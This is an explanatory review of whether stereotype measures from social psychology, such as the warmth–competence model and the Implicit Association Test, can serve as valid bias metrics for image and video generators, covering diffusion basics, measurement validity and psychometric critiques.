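# Can social psychology's stereotype measures give valid bias metrics for image and video generators?

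## What makes a bias score for an image generator valid?

A text-to-image generator is a computer model that makes a picture from a written request, called a prompt. People use these generators for advertisements, textbooks and news illustrations, and researchers have worried for some years about stereotypes in the pictures. To audit a generator, researchers typically request many pictures of, say, a nurse or an engineer, and summarize the results as a number, called a bias score. Many of these scores borrow from social psychology, where researchers have long measured stereotypes in people and argued about how to do it. Judging whether the borrowing works takes some knowledge of how generators make pictures and what psychologists mean when they call a measure valid.

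### From a prompt to a picture

Most of the generators in these audits are diffusion models. During training, a network learns to predict the random noise that has been added to pictures. To make a new picture, the program starts from pure noise and applies the network repeatedly, removing a little of the predicted noise each time, until a picture is left. *Operationalizing Fairness in Text-to-Image Models* (Smith, Thirugnana Sambandham and colleagues, 2026) divides a generator into a text encoder that turns the prompt into numbers, a backbone that removes the noise guided by those numbers, and a decoder that expands the compressed result to full size. Video generators apply the same idea to a sequence of frames.

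The starting noise depends on a seed, a number that sets the computer's random number routine. Chakraborty, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *Strike a POSE*, write the whole process as x = G(c, s), where the generator G takes a prompt c and a seed s and returns a picture x. Repeating a prompt with the same seed gives the same picture, but changing the seed gives a new one, often of a different person. A prompt such as "an engineer" therefore produces a range of pictures across seeds, and an auditor has to sample that range.

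A prompt such as "an engineer" leaves much unspecified. *Underspecification in Scene Description-to-Depiction Tasks* (Hutchinson, Baldridge and Prabhakaran, 2022) points out that any description of reasonable length omits much of what a picture must show. "A man counting money in a car", for example, omits the currency and the side the steering wheel is on. Similarly, a realistic picture of a person usually has to indicate gender and skin colour, even if the prompt mentions neither. A generator could avoid this, for instance by turning the person away from the viewer, but generators seldom do. For *A Friendly Face* (2023), annotators looked at pictures from Midjourney, a commercial generator. At least one annotator found no visual cue to the person's gender in only 6% of the pictures, and the share was the same for skin colour. A prompt that doesn't specify the attribute under study is a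 neutral prompt, and whatever the generator depicts for that attribute is its default.

A generator's defaults come from its training data but distort it. Smith and colleagues cite an audit in which the prompt "engineer" produced about 10% women, compared with 25% in the training pictures. The generator also fills in details missing from the prompt in stages. Yamamoto, Yoshida and Shimizu (2026), in *Interpreting Diffusion Model Activations in Natural Language*, trained a language model to answer questions about the finished picture from the generator's internal activity partway through generation. Answers about layout and lighting improved little after step 6 of 28, while answers about clothing, hair and colour kept improving.

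*Hallucination as an Upper Bound* (2025) defines "attribute hallucination" as any attribute in the picture that the prompt does not imply, and gives the example of "a doctor" that consistently comes out as a man in a white coat. Taken literally, the definition covers nearly every realistic picture of a person, since each has to show some age and some clothing. An auditor can reasonably fault a generator for adding the same attribute consistently, rather than for adding one at all, and measuring that consistency requires images from many seeds.

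### Embeddings and judges

Nobody wants to look at a hundred thousand pictures, so auditors hand most of the looking to software. Two kinds matter here.

The first kind works with embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers by which a model represents a word, an image or a video, so that similar items lie close together. The usual yardstick of closeness is cosine similarity. For two embeddings u and v it is

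cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖),

that is, the sum of the products of matching entries, divided by the lengths of the two lists when one treats them as arrows. It equals 1 when the arrows point the same way, 0 when they stand at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions. CLIP is a widely used model that places images and text in one such space, which lets an auditor compute how close a picture of a woman at a desk lies to the word "competent". The same model often serves as the text encoder inside the generator. Ross, Hall and colleagues (2024), in *What makes a good metric?*, examined a score that uses CLIP similarity to check whether a picture matches its prompt. They found it largely indifferent to sentence structure, in line with earlier work suggesting that CLIP treats a sentence more or less as a bag of words.

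The second kind is the judge model, a vision-language model that takes a picture and a question and returns a label or a rating. Its reliability depends heavily on the question. In *BiasIG*, Luo, Huang and colleagues (2026) had ten annotators label the people in 1,000 generated images, then compared several models with those labels. CLIP, used as a simple labeller, agreed with the annotators on sex for 87.2% of the images, on race for 71.4% and on age for only 37.9%. A vision-language model they had further trained on about 195,000 labelled faces reached 100% on sex, 98.6% on race and 95.2% on age. There are no comparable correct labels for a trait like competence, because how competent someone looks depends partly on the viewer.

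### What "bias" refers to

Auditors use the one word for at least three different findings.

The most familiar kind of bias concerns who appears in the images. For *A Large Scale Analysis of Gender Biases in Text-to-Image Generative Models*, Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues (2025) wrote 3,217 gender-neutral prompts, made 200 images per prompt with each of five generators, and kept about 2.3 million images in which software could assign a perceived gender. Women predominated in scenes of care, and men in technical and physical work. Such counts need a baseline, and Smith and colleagues describe two common ones, equal shares and real workforce statistics. A generator that shows women in a quarter of its pictures of engineers is biased by the first baseline but may well not be by the second. Smith and colleagues use "bias" only for the measured disparity and "fairness" for the goal, and they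 complain, with some justice, that researchers often conflate the two.

Counting how often each gender appears stops being useful once the user names the gender, because the generator will usually comply. It may still portray women and men differently, which Chakraborty and colleagues call depiction bias. They make pairs of pictures from the same seed, changing only the word "man" to "woman", so that the gender word is the sole cause of any difference within a pair. The depiction bias for an occupation is the average over seeds of φ(woman's picture) − φ(man's picture), where φ(x) is a list of visible facts about the person in picture x, such as pose, gaze and objects in hand. In their pairs, the men tend to do the job while the women pose for the camera. Facial expression differs too. *The Digital Mirror* (2025) studied 602 people in pictures from DALL·E 3 and Ideogram, and found that 72.9%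 of the women smile, compared with 29.5% of the men.

A third finding is that a generator associates a group with an idea, which no single picture can reveal. Luo and colleagues compare prompts of opposite value, such as "rich" and "poor". If White people exceed their expected share in both sets of pictures, the generator overrepresents them regardless of the prompt, a pattern the researchers call ignorance. If White people exceed their share in the "rich" pictures but fall short of it in the "poor" ones, the generator associates wealth with White people, which the researchers call discrimination. The measures derived from social psychology mostly test for such associations.

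The three do not always occur together. A generator could draw equal numbers of women and men as engineers but show every woman smiling at the camera with idle hands. Evidence that a score measures one of the three is therefore weak evidence that it measures another.

### From a concept to a score

Competence, intelligence and prejudice are what psychologists call constructs. Unlike height, one cannot observe them directly and has to infer them from things one can observe. Jacobs and Wallach (2019), in *Measurement and Fairness*, argue that much of the harm from automated systems arises from a mismatch between a construct and the procedure used to measure it. Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Generative AI Systems is a Social Science Measurement Challenge*, divide measurement into four stages: a loose background concept, a narrower and explicit definition, a measuring procedure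 based on that definition, and the resulting scores.

Suppose an auditor suspects that a generator makes women look less competent at their jobs than men. That suspicion is the background concept. The auditor defines competence as the ability and assertiveness that adult viewers perceive in the person. The procedure covers 50 occupations, with 200 seeds for each. Each seed is used to generate one image of a man and one of a woman, and a judge model rates each person's competence from 1 to 7. The score for an occupation is the men's average rating minus the women's. Suppose it is 0.6 for engineers.

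Keeping the links apart makes it easier to see what a critic is objecting to. A critic who thinks assertiveness has no place in competence disputes the definition, which anyone can do without knowing about software, while one who suspects that the judge model gives people lower scores for wearing overalls disputes the procedure. Wallach and colleagues think that machine-learning researchers often go straight from the loose concept to the procedure without defining the concept first. Their examples are StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs, two popular stereotype tests for language models, for which crowdworkers had to decide for themselves whether a true generalisation about a group counts as a stereotype.

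The scores also depend on which pictures the auditor samples. A gap of 0.6 in pictures made from ordinary users' requests may not hold in pictures made from prompts designed to provoke the generator, or vice versa.

### Reliability

A measurement is reliable to the extent that repeating it gives the same result. Jacobs and Wallach give the example of a New York teacher with more than 26 years' experience whose score from a statistical model went from 6 out of 100 one year to 96 the next, although hardly anyone's teaching changes that much in a year.

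An image generator returns the same picture for the same prompt and seed, so an auditor who repeats a test exactly will get nearly the same score and learn almost nothing. A repeat is more informative when it changes something that shouldn't matter, such as using new seeds, slightly different wording, or another judge model of similar quality. If the engineers' gap of 0.6 falls to 0.1 when "working as an engineer" becomes "an engineer at work", the original gap was mostly due to the wording. A changed score can also be correct if the company has updated the generator in the meantime.

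Averaging over more pictures reduces random error in a bias score, but not systematic error. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) treats random error as a problem of reliability and systematic error as a problem of validity. Jacobs and Wallach write a single measurement of a person's height as the true height plus an error. If the errors scatter evenly around zero, the average of many measurements approaches the true height. But they also cite a study of dating websites, where men exaggerated their height more often than women did, and by more. Averaging a million such profiles would still give the wrong height difference between men and women. Similarly, if a judge model rated women as less competent whatever the picture showed, the auditor's score would be very reliable but still wrong.

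*Undesirable Biases in NLP* (2022) explains that unreliable and invalid bias scores need different repairs. If scores vary inconsistently, the definition of bias may be sound but the measurement procedure poor. A procedure that gives consistent scores but doesn't measure the intended bias may still be useful for measuring something else.

### Kinds of validity

Construct validity is how well a score reflects what it is said to measure. Jacobs and Wallach treat it as a matter of degree, with researchers building support for it from several kinds of evidence. Validating the auditor's competence gap as a measure of bias would require most of these kinds.

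A procedure has *content validity* if it covers the whole definition and nothing else. The auditor defined competence as ability and assertiveness, so a judge model that responds only to smart clothes would miss most of it. Real audits have this problem too. *The Digital Mirror* measures kindness and warmth by whether the person smiles, which is easy to count but leaves out trustworthiness, a large part of what psychologists mean by warmth.

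To test *convergent validity*, the auditor would compare the score with another, trusted measure of the same construct. For example, people could rate the same pictures, and occupations with a large gap in the judge model's ratings should also have a large gap in the human ratings. Published correlations of this kind need checking. Yamani and Baslyman (2024) used face-analysis software to label race in pictures from Stable Diffusion 2.1, an older open generator, and computed a diversity score for each of six occupations. These scores correlated at 0.94 with scores from human labels, and they concluded that the software could replace the human in that context. With only six occupations, however, a correlation of 0.94 means that the two rankings differ by one swap of adjacent occupations. The human labels were also made by correcting the software's labels, which makes agreement more likely.

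*Discriminant validity* means that the score does not track things other than the construct. Chakraborty and colleagues found that generators draw women as younger in better-paid jobs. If the judge model rates young people as less competent, a gender gap in competence scores among surgeons or lawyers could reflect age instead. The auditor could test this by comparing pairs in which the man and the woman look equally old. The auditor should also match the pairs on smiling, because a competence score that mostly registers the absence of a smile may be measuring a lack of warmth.

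*Criterion validity* is how well the score agrees with or predicts a measure outside the test. Jacobs and Wallach discuss nearly the same idea under the name predictive validity. The auditor might show people the pictures for each occupation, then ask how well a woman would do the job. If the score means what it seems to, opinions should shift most for the occupations with the widest gap. The outside measure can also be a likely cause of the bias, such as the share of women in the occupation. Jacobs and Wallach describe a failure of this kind in American health care, where a model used patients' expected costs as a stand-in for their needs. Black and white patients with the same expected costs were not equally healthy.

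Even a score that passes all these tests may be a waste of effort. *Incremental validity* is what a score predicts beyond what a simpler measure already predicts. The obvious rival to the competence gap is a plain count of the women who appear when the prompt is neutral. Write R² for the share of the variation in viewers' opinions that a prediction accounts for. The incremental validity of the gap is then

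R²(count and gap together) − R²(count alone).

If that difference is close to zero, the auditor could have counted instead of using the judge model. Jacobs and Wallach quote a similar point from political science, that a new measure that captures exactly what the old one did "is probably unnecessary". Ross and colleagues ran a related check on four scores for how well pictures match their prompts. The three scores based on asking a model questions about the picture correlated only weakly with the CLIP-based one, so they may add something to it, but they correlated with each other strongly enough to seem partly interchangeable.

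### Why auditors turned to social psychology

Much of the push to define bias carefully came from research on text. In *Language (Technology) is Power*, Blodgett, Barocas and colleagues (2020) reviewed 146 papers about bias in language systems and found that the motives were often vague and the methods didn't match them well. For example, about a fifth of the papers mentioned unfair allocation of things like jobs or credit, but only four proposed a way to measure it. Blodgett and colleagues urged researchers to draw on scholarship from outside computer science and to state which system behaviours are harmful, to whom and why.

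They singled out papers on stereotyping as an exception, since these already drew on outside literature. The best-known example adapts the Implicit Association Test to word embeddings. The original test infers a person's associations from differences in how quickly they sort items. Later work added the stereotype content model, the theory that people judge groups mainly on warmth and competence. Both are attractive because they come with explicit definitions and many results from human studies, which an auditor could not put together alone.

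Borrowing a test supplies a procedure, and perhaps a definition, but it does not show who is harmed by a generator's associations, so it does not by itself meet the demand that Blodgett and colleagues made. Wallach and colleagues want machine-learning researchers to learn from social science, but they warn against applying tests designed for humans to generative systems without rethinking them. On their account, a measure that has proved valid in one setting must be validated again in the next, and testing a generator is very different from testing a person at a keyboard.

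## Does the warmth and competence model hold up in people?

Problems with warmth and competence as measures of people's stereotypes carry over to audits that use them. The two dimensions come from the stereotype content model, which Fiske, Cuddy and colleagues (2002) proposed in *A Model of (Often Mixed) Stereotype Content* as an alternative to the usual view of prejudice as simple dislike. The model assumes that people need to know whether an unfamiliar group means well and whether it can act on its intentions. They see the group as warm if it seems to mean well, and as competent if it seems able to act on its intentions. The researchers expected many groups to score high on one dimension and low on the other.

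### Placing a group on the map

The researchers first asked 31 people in Amherst, Massachusetts, which types of people society sorts into groups. They drew up a list of 23 groups, based partly on the answers and partly on their own interests, and 73 students and 38 other adults then rated the groups. Participants judged how well each adjective fitted a group, from 1 ("not at all") to 5 ("extremely"). The competence adjectives were competent, confident, independent, competitive and intelligent, and the warmth adjectives were tolerant, warm, good-natured and sincere. Participants also answered questions about the group's status, such as how prestigious its members' jobs are, and about competition, such as whether resources for the group come at the expense of "people like me".

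Participants were told to ignore their own beliefs and report how American society views each group. This makes it easier to admit to an ugly stereotype, but the scores then describe what participants think other people believe. A shared stereotype is arguably more useful than a private one for comparison with a generator, because generators learn from pictures made by many people.

Averaging over participants gives each group a warmth score and a competence score, which place it on a two-dimensional map. A clustering program then identifies sets of groups that lie close together. A second study, with 148 students, used a new list of groups and somewhat different adjectives, adding "friendly" and "trustworthy" to warmth and "capable" and "skillful" to competence. A third used only six groups and two adjectives per dimension, with five samples ranging from Colorado students to Florida retirees.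 The table shows three groups from the third study, plus a cluster from the second because no group in the third scored high on both dimensions.

| Group | Competence | Warmth | Predicted emotion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rich people | 4.34 | 2.48 | Envy |
| Elderly people | 3.02 | 4.15 | Pity |
| Welfare recipients | 1.86 | 2.42 | Contempt |
| Christians, middle-class people, students, White people and women (average) | 3.78 | 3.79 | Admiration |

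"High" and "low" are relative to the other groups on the list. Elderly people are the standard example of a group seen as warm but incompetent, yet their competence score is at the midpoint of the scale. They count as low because of how the other groups scored, and a different list would move the boundaries between high and low. In the second study, the researchers dropped drug dealers from the analysis because their warmth score, 1.45, was so far below every other group's.

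A group's position also depends on how finely the questionnaire divides people. In earlier surveys, Black people had landed in the middle of the map. When the researchers asked separately about Black professionals and poor Black people, the professionals scored high on competence and the poor scored low on both dimensions, so the middling score had been an average of two different stereotypes. Ratings of women also vary by subgroup. Students rated women in general 0.44 points higher on warmth than on competence, but in the third study housewives scored 3.94 on warmth and feminists 2.75. An auditor who wants to know whether a generator reproduces a stereotype of women therefore has to specify which group of women the stereotype describes.

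### Causes and consequences

The model also explains these stereotypes by proposing that high status makes a group seem competent and that competing with the rest of society makes it seem cold. In all three 2002 studies, the correlation between a group's status and how competent it seemed was 0.97 or 0.98. Competition predicted coldness less well, with correlations of 0.53 to 0.69 across groups and much weaker ones within individual participants' answers.

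A correlation of 0.98 between status and competence suggests that the two scales may measure the same thing, an objection that Fiske and colleagues raised themselves. They replied that having a prestigious job differs from being capable, and that participants could easily have believed that people at the top inherited their position or cheated. They also removed a question about education, which overlapped with intelligence, and the correlation stayed at 0.98. They make a convincing case that the concepts differ, but a less convincing one that the scores do. If status predicts competence almost perfectly, the competence scale has poor discriminant validity for comparing groups. Software that responded only to signs of wealth in a picture could probably reproduce much of the human ranking of groups by competence.

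Defenders of the model attribute the weaker link between competition and warmth to the original questions. Fiske's lecture slides, *Measuring Subtle Bias*, note that these covered competition over resources but not over values. Work from 2015 added values to the measure of competition and gave trustworthiness and morality more weight in the measure of warmth. The regression coefficient then went from −0.30 to −1.11. The model also has experimental support. In one study, pairs of students played either a cooperative or a competitive game. Cooperation made the partner seem warmer, and status made the partner seem more competent.

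The emotions in the table fit less well. When 55 students rated the feelings that each group provokes, the competent but cold groups drew far more envy than any other cluster (2.58 out of 5), but even more admiration (2.82). Poor people, welfare recipients and homeless people drew the most contempt of any cluster (2.50), but more pity (3.39). The predicted emotion therefore distinguishes the clusters, but it is not always the strongest feeling people have about a group.

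Cuddy, Fiske and Glick extended the model to behaviour in *The BIAS Map* (2007), short for "behaviors from intergroup affect and stereotypes". They distinguished active behaviour, such as helping or attacking a group, from passive behaviour, such as associating with its members or excluding them. They predicted that a group's perceived warmth determines whether people actively help or harm it, because its intentions seem to call for a response. Its perceived competence should determine whether people associate with it or neglect it, because a competent group has something to offer.

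A telephone survey of 571 American adults, weighted to represent the country, mostly supported this. Cuddy, Fiske and Glick (2008), in *Warmth and Competence as Universal Dimensions of Social Perception*, give the correlations across 20 groups:

| | Active help | Active harm | Passive help | Passive harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warmth | 0.73 | −0.55 | 0.45 | −0.24 |
| Competence | 0.08 | −0.20 | 0.77 | −0.68 |

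The only prediction about emotions that failed at this level was that envy leads to active harm, with a correlation of just 0.22. Cuddy and colleagues suggest that people attack envied groups mainly when a society is under stress, as in Nazi Germany or Rwanda. In a follow-up study, they found that anger accounted for the link between envy and harm. The explanation is plausible, but they arrived at it after seeing the first result.

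None of these studies observed behaviour, which is a more general weakness. Survey participants said how Americans treat each group just after saying how Americans see it, so some of the agreement may come from trying to be consistent. The experiments avoid part of this problem. Describing an invented immigrant group as warm or cold, or competent or incompetent, changed how students expected to treat it, in the predicted pattern. In another experiment, students imagined being assigned a partner for a course project and said whether they would share notes with them or take undue credit for their work. These are still intentions, so the criterion validity of the two dimensions is better established for what people expect to do than for what they do.

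### Other countries

The evidence that the model is universal comes mostly from repeating the research in different countries. Fiske lists studies from dozens of countries on several continents, and most of these studies asked people to name groups in their own society and then rate them. *Stereotypes of Social Groups in Mainland China* cites earlier tests in Germany, Norway, India and Romania. Recent studies include *The Covered Face of Stereotypes*, in which Brasil, Cúnico and Costa (2025) surveyed 245 people in southern Brazil and added gender to the groups their participants had named.

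The correlation between groups' warmth and competence varies widely between countries. Across 37 national samples, Fiske reports an average correlation of 0.40, with a range from −0.19 to 0.91. At 0.91, the two scales share 83% of their variation, so a single scale from bad to good could replace both with little loss. Fiske treats the variation between countries as a finding, since more unequal societies tend to have more mixed stereotypes, in which a group rates high on one scale and low on the other. This may be because a large gap between rich and poor is easier to justify if each group is seen as having some good quality. However, the correlation between a country's inequality and its warmth-competence correlation is −0.34, which leaves nearly nine-tenths of the variation between countries unexplained.

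These surveys show that people in many places can rate groups on both dimensions and that the ratings usually spread out. They don't show that the items work the same way for different groups or in different languages.

### Do the items measure two things?

The standard way to check is confirmatory factor analysis. It assumes that a person's rating x of a group on one item, say "sincere", follows

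x = τ + λW + e,

where W is the warmth that the person attributes to the group, λ is how steeply the rating rises with W, τ is the starting level and e is random error. The other warmth items get their own τ and λ but share the same W, and the competence items share a second factor. The model then implies a particular pattern of correlations. Someone who rates a group as unusually sincere should also rate it as unusually friendly, and any connection between "sincere" and "skillful" should run through the correlation between the two factors. If the observed pattern is too different, the model fails.

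A fair comparison of average scores between groups requires each item to have equal λ and an equal starting level τ in those groups, which psychologists call scalar invariance. Equal λ alone (metric invariance) is enough for comparing correlations. If participants consider teenagers and pensioners equally warm, but rate teenagers half a point lower on "trustworthy" because the word makes them think of lending someone a car, τ for that item differs between the two groups. Teenagers then get a lower average warmth score even though participants don't see them as colder. In practice, researchers accept partial invariance, where at least two items per dimension have equal values in all the groups.

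Friehs, Kotzur and colleagues (2022), in *Examining the Structural Validity of Stereotype Content Scales*, ran these tests on existing data on 31,673 participants from 66 publications. They analysed English-language and German data separately.

| | English | German |
|---|---|---|
| Datasets | 78 | 29 |
| Average reliability, warmth / competence | 0.84 / 0.83 | 0.85 / 0.81 |
| Rated groups for which two factors fit | 204 of 586 (35%) | 178 of 507 (35%) |
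| Rated groups with comparable averages | 67 of 586 (11%) | 58 of 507 (11%) |
| Datasets with at least two comparable groups | 21 (27%) | 14 (48%) |

Even the criterion in the last row is lenient. One English dataset passes because two of its 30 groups are comparable. Only five of the 107 datasets allowed a fully invariant comparison of all the groups the original researchers had compared.

The scales are still reliable, but this may be because the items all pick up the same unintended thing, most obviously a general good or bad opinion of the group. *Extracting the Evaluations of Stereotypes* (2017) argues that competence, morality and sociability items share a large amount of variance for this reason, and that the usual factor models cannot account for it.

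Cuddy and colleagues defend the model against the objection that it only measures general approval. They accept that warmth and competence are both good traits, but think that a map with approval on one axis and strength or activity on the other would probably be their own map turned by 45 degrees. Approval would then be roughly warmth plus competence, and strength roughly competence minus warmth. One axis is clearly not enough, because rich people and elderly people have fairly similar totals for warmth plus competence in the 2002 ratings but clearly different stereotypes.

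The factor analyses don't quite contradict this, because they look at a different kind of variation. They measure how people differ in their ratings of a single group, whereas the map averages over people and shows how the groups differ. People rating the rich could disagree mainly about how much society likes them, while the rich still differ from the elderly in two distinct ways. This makes the failed two-factor models less of a problem, but not the missing invariance, because the map is meant to compare the averages of different groups.

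Friehs and colleagues say that not all research with the model is invalid, and that their own earlier studies have the same problems. Many of the datasets were small for this kind of analysis, which can itself make a model fit badly. Similar problems are common in other fields of psychology. A separate check of 15 established scales, which didn't include warmth and competence, found mixed or poor factor structure in 76% of cases. Friehs and colleagues attribute much of the problem to the items. The original scales came from small, similar samples of people who each gave as many as 598 answers, and later researchers added and removed adjectives, often without giving a reason.

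If the items are at fault, better items should help, and some evidence suggests they do. *On the Structural Validity, Measurement and Advanced Statistical Modelling*, a doctoral thesis on the model (Friehs, 2021), includes a new German scale for occupational stereotypes that performed well in factor analyses. In the same thesis, a study of refugee groups used less carefully developed items, which failed the two-factor test for 6 of 16 groups. The occupational scale's performance is encouraging for image audits, many of which are about occupations, but an auditor would have to use that scale or one built with similar care.

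Translation adds another difficulty, which seems to affect competence more than warmth. *Comparing Social Perceptions of Culturally Emic Protagonists Using the Stereotype Content Model* (Schemmerling, Friehs and colleagues, 2023) uses data from 2,901 people in eight countries, who rated their head of state, physicians and the protest movement against COVID measures. Across all eight countries, the warmth items had comparable factor loadings (λ) for all three targets and comparable intercepts (τ) for two. For competence, 25 of 57 analyses failed even the most basic requirement, that the items form the same pattern in each country. The researchers mainly had to drop the agency items, which included "influential", "assertive" and "persistent". However, the test results can depend on which countries are compared. Warmth ratings of the head of state failed when the researchers compared Portugal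 with Brazil, but passed when they added Spain and Argentina.

The model holds up only as a rough guide to how groups are seen. Elderly people scored 1.67 points higher on warmth than rich people on a five-point scale, and the wording of a few items is unlikely to explain a difference that large. It is much less certain that feminists, at 2.75, really have a warmer image than rich people, at 2.48. Unfortunately, an auditor comparing pictures of two groups will probably be interested in differences close to this 0.27-point gap.

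### Are these the right two dimensions?

Even good items would not show whether people think in terms of warmth and competence without being asked to. Researchers have successfully mapped animals and commercial brands on these two dimensions. Fiske counts this as evidence for the model, but it could also mean that people will rate almost anything on a scale they are given.

The best-known rival to the warmth and competence model is the ABC model (agency, beliefs and communion), which Alex Koch and colleagues proposed in 2016. They started without rating scales, asking people to arrange a large number of groups in space so that similar groups were close together. The two dimensions that best described these arrangements were agency, meaning socioeconomic success, and beliefs, running from conservative to progressive. Warmth, which is close to communion, was not one of them.

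Status and competence correlate at about 0.98 across groups, so the two camps have practically the same vertical axis and disagree mainly about the other one. Nicolas, Bai and Fiske (2022), in *A Spontaneous Stereotype Content Model*, also point out that the arrangement task still depends on researchers' prior choices. An arrangement has no labels, so researchers have to interpret it by correlating it with ratings on scales they picked in advance.

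The two sides eventually ran a study together. Koch, Imhoff and colleagues (2020), a team that included Fiske, collected data from 2,356 people on four continents and found that people agree less about which groups are warm than about which are competent. This could explain why warmth did not appear in the average arrangement of groups. If conservatives put the clergy with the warm groups and progressives put them with the cold ones, the two placements partly cancel out in the average, even though everyone was thinking about warmth. Average warmth may also be an unsuitable standard for some groups, because people may not share a stereotype of how warm those groups are.

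In 2021 Andrea Abele, Naomi Ellemers, Fiske, Koch and Vincent Yzerbyt, who had worked on competing models, published a synthesis with two dimensions. The horizontal dimension is about getting along with others and covers sociability and morality. The vertical dimension is about getting ahead and covers ability and assertiveness. Through this synthesis, assertiveness became part of competence in the broad sense common in image audits. The original model had kept assertiveness somewhat separate. Cuddy and colleagues preferred the term "competence" to "agency" because a person can have a skill without acting on it.

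The agreement to merge agency with competence may not last. *Ability, Assertiveness, Morality, and Friendliness* (2025) reviews the items that five competing models used between 2002 and 2023, and argues that the variety of those items challenges the merger. The trouble that Schemmerling and colleagues had with agency items also casts doubt on it. An auditor could avoid the dispute by scoring ability and assertiveness separately, though this would make the questionnaire longer.

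Warmth has a similar problem, as several psychologists think morality should be treated separately from sociability. A con artist, for example, can be very sociable. Nicolas and colleagues cite findings that overall impressions of a person depend more on morality than on sociability, and that people care more about their own group's morality than about its competence. However, Schemmerling and colleagues cite a 2022 study in which the facets within each dimension correlated so highly that they were hard to tell apart in practice.

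### What people say without a scale

Nicolas and colleagues took the most direct approach. Across four studies, they asked 1,470 people to type in the characteristics that came to mind for groups such as nurses, bankers or immigrants. Software then used dictionaries to sort the words into categories, counting "amicable" as sociability, for example. In an early report on three of the studies, Fiske says about 31% of the responses concerned competence and about 28% concerned warmth. Together, these two dimensions, which were chosen in advance, cover more than half of what people said. That is a good result for a theory that critics say assumes its conclusions.

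The remaining responses include beliefs and status, as the ABC model would predict, but also health, deviance and appearance, which neither model covers. Appearance is the most important omission for an audit of pictures. If a generator drew everyone in a group as old, thin or shabby, warmth and competence scales would detect this only to the extent that it made the people look less friendly or less able.

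Since Fiske helped to run these studies, they extend the original model more than they challenge it. She defends the original by arguing that people judge others to decide how to act, so the dimensions should depend on the situation. When participants chose what they wanted to know about an unfamiliar group, warmth was always among the top choices, especially if the group was moving into their neighbourhood. The group's beliefs mattered relatively more when the group was more distant.

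Free responses also separate two properties that a rating scale conflates. *Direction* is whether the stereotype is high or low on a dimension, for example whether a group seems warm or cold. *Representativeness* is how much of the stereotype concerns that dimension. Suppose people produce 100 words about farmers and 100 about Christians. If 10 of the words about farmers and 60 of the words about Christians concern warmth, and all of these are favourable, the direction is the same for both groups, but the representativeness of warmth is 0.1 for farmers and 0.6 for Christians.

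Nicolas and colleagues found that adding free responses to the scales predicted people's attitudes towards groups better than the scales alone, and that representativeness accounted for part of the improvement. An auditor would want this kind of incremental validity, although the outcome was again what people said about a group, not how they treated it. An ordinary questionnaire doesn't measure representativeness. A warmth rating of 4 for farmers doesn't show whether warmth is the first thing people associate with farmers or something they consider only because they are asked about it.

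## How well does the Implicit Association Test work in people?

The Implicit Association Test (IAT), which Anthony Greenwald and colleagues introduced in 1998, is meant to measure associations without relying on questionnaires, which record only what people can and will report. Participants sort words and pictures into categories as fast as they can, and researchers infer from their speed which ideas they associate. Anyone can take the test for free on the website of Project Implicit, a nonprofit that gives visitors feedback on their supposed biases and uses the data for research.

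Most arguments about the IAT concern the race version, which compares how strongly people associate Black and White people with good and bad. Röhner and Iliescu (2023), in *On the Death of Implicit Association Tests (IATs)*, point out that the IAT is a method and that each version has its own reliability and validity, so a fault in the race version may not affect a version about gender and careers. Critics have attacked the race version's reliability, its ability to predict behaviour and the claim that it reveals an attitude that questionnaires miss. They could easily be right about only some of these points.

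### Seven blocks and one score

Faces and words appear one at a time in the middle of the screen. The participant presses a left or right key for each, following the category labels in the upper corners. The usual race IAT has seven blocks, with trial numbers here from Elder, Wilson and Calanchini (2023), who used it to study the mental processes behind the answers:

| Block | One key | Other key | Trials |
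|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Black faces | White faces | 20 |
| 2 | Bad words | Good words | 20 |
| 3 and 4 | Black faces and bad words | White faces and good words | 60 |
| 5 | White faces | Black faces | 20 |
| 6 and 7 | White faces and bad words | Black faces and good words | 60 |

Blocks 1, 2 and 5 are practice. Researchers call blocks 3 and 4 the compatible phase and blocks 6 and 7 the incompatible phase, because they assume that most participants associate White people with good. Someone with this association can treat "White or good" almost as a single category, but has to keep two unrelated rules in mind for "Black or good". They should therefore respond more slowly in the incompatible phase. Researchers can give half the participants the two phases in reverse order, so that practice does not always favour the same pairing.

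The score, D, is the difference between the average response times in the two phases, divided by the standard deviation of all the response times:

D = (mean incompatible time − mean compatible time) / standard deviation

Suppose a participant gives only four answers in each phase. In the compatible phase they take 550, 650, 800 and 1,000 milliseconds, an average of 750. In the incompatible phase they take 600, 750, 900 and 1,150 milliseconds, an average of 850. The difference is 100 milliseconds and the standard deviation of all eight times is about 207, so D is 100/207, or about 0.48. Someone who took twice as long over every answer would have a difference of 200 and a standard deviation of about 414, and so the same D. Actual scoring is more complicated, and Röhner and Iliescu count ten variants, some of which account for errors.

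A D above zero supposedly means the participant evaluates White people more positively than Black people, and a D below zero the reverse. Because D is relative, it does not distinguish someone who likes White people and feels neutral about Black people from someone who feels neutral about White people and dislikes Black people. To study a stereotype, researchers replace "good" and "bad" with traits or roles. Tests for generators use the same subtraction and division, but with similarities between embeddings instead of response times.

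### Do people get the same score twice?

Psychologists distinguish two kinds of reliability. Internal consistency is how well different parts of one sitting agree, and test-retest reliability is the correlation between scores from separate sittings. According to a meta-analysis that Röhner and Iliescu cite, IATs have a respectable average internal consistency of 0.80 but an average test-retest reliability of only 0.50. Retest correlations are about 0.70 for IATs on political attitudes and 0.50 for those on stereotypes.

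If scores follow a normal distribution, a retest correlation of 0.50 means that someone who scores above the median on one day has a two-thirds chance of doing so again on another, compared with one half by chance alone. The test is therefore too unreliable to tell a person how biased they are, but this unreliability is much less of a problem when comparing the averages of large groups.

Averaging several sittings also helps. If a single test has reliability r, the average of k tests has reliability

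kr / (1 + (k − 1)r).

Röhner and Iliescu cite a study in which averaging repeated tests raised the retest reliability to 0.89. By the formula, reaching 0.89 from 0.50 takes about eight tests. Röhner and Iliescu compare repeated testing to taking someone's blood pressure several times, but warn that participants who take the test many times get better at faking it and are more likely to drop out.

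Since the parts of a single sitting agree fairly well, something other than random error must differ between sittings. Elder and colleagues looked for this difference in six datasets covering 2,036 participants, who each took the race IAT twice, between a few minutes and two years apart. They used models that estimate from correct and incorrect answers how often different mental processes drive a response. Suppose a White face appears while "White" shares a key with "bad". A participant may have an association between White and good that pulls them towards the wrong key, may work out which key is correct, and may suppress the association when the two conflict. If none of these processes determines the response, the participant guesses.

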